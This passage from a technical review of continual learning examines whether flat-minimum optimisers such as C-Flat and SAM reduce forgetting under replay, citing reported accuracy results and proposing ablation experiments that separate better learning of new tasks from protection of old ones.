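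The gains also came partly from learning new tasks better. Li and colleagues compared accuracy on old and new tasks after the last CIFAR-100 task. With WA, C-Flat raised accuracy on the new task from 56.6 to 69.4 percent, while accuracy on the old tasks fell from 51.5 to 51.3 percent. With plain replay, accuracy rose 2.0 points on the new task and 0.9 points on the old ones. With MEMO, accuracy on the old tasks rose 2.7 points, so C-Flat can help with old tasks too, but it often helps more with the new one.

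They also note that C-Flat seemed to increase forgetting in four of seven cases, which they attribute to its higher initial accuracy on each task. A model that falls from 90 to 75 percent has forgotten more than one that falls from 80 to 70, but it is still more accurate. This is a fair defence of C-Flat as an optimiser, but it is also evidence that C-Flat mainly helps the network generalise within each task, rather than protecting old tasks when the weights change.

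Testing that protection requires measuring the curvature of the old task's loss on fresh examples. Li and Tang report no sharpness measurements, and the C-Flat papers report none for held-out images from old tasks. The FS-DGPM paper plots the loss on each old task's full training set, which includes the examples missing from the buffer. But the plots move the weights in random directions, which rarely include the steep ones that training on new tasks tends to follow.

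Shi and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue for the first task while the network learned later tasks. It stayed lower when they also penalised changes to important weights. Both versions used the SAM step, so the difference reflects the penalty rather than SAM. A network that stays closer to its old weights should keep more of the old curvature anyway.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

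Researchers could apply the uphill step to only the new batch or only the buffer batch, much as Zhang and colleagues transformed only the new images or only the stored ones. If flattening reduces buffer overfitting, using the step on the buffer batch alone should produce most of the gain and narrow the difference in loss between stored and discarded examples. If it mainly helps the network learn new tasks, using the step on the new batch alone should work about as well as using it on both.

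Testing whether flatness protects the first task from later weight changes requires a different comparison. One network would learn the first task with SAM and another with SGD, stopping at the same training loss, and both would then use ordinary replay with the same buffer. If flatness protects the first task, the SAM network should forget less even though nothing flattens its loss during replay. Researchers would also need to measure how far the weights move and the curvature of the loss on unseen first-task examples along the path the weights take.

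A further run could replace the uphill step with a random step of the same length. Chen and colleagues tried this control in ordinary training, and the batch-specific direction gave better results than a random one. Repeating it with replay would show whether the optimiser has to find a sharp direction or whether random changes to the weights during training are enough.
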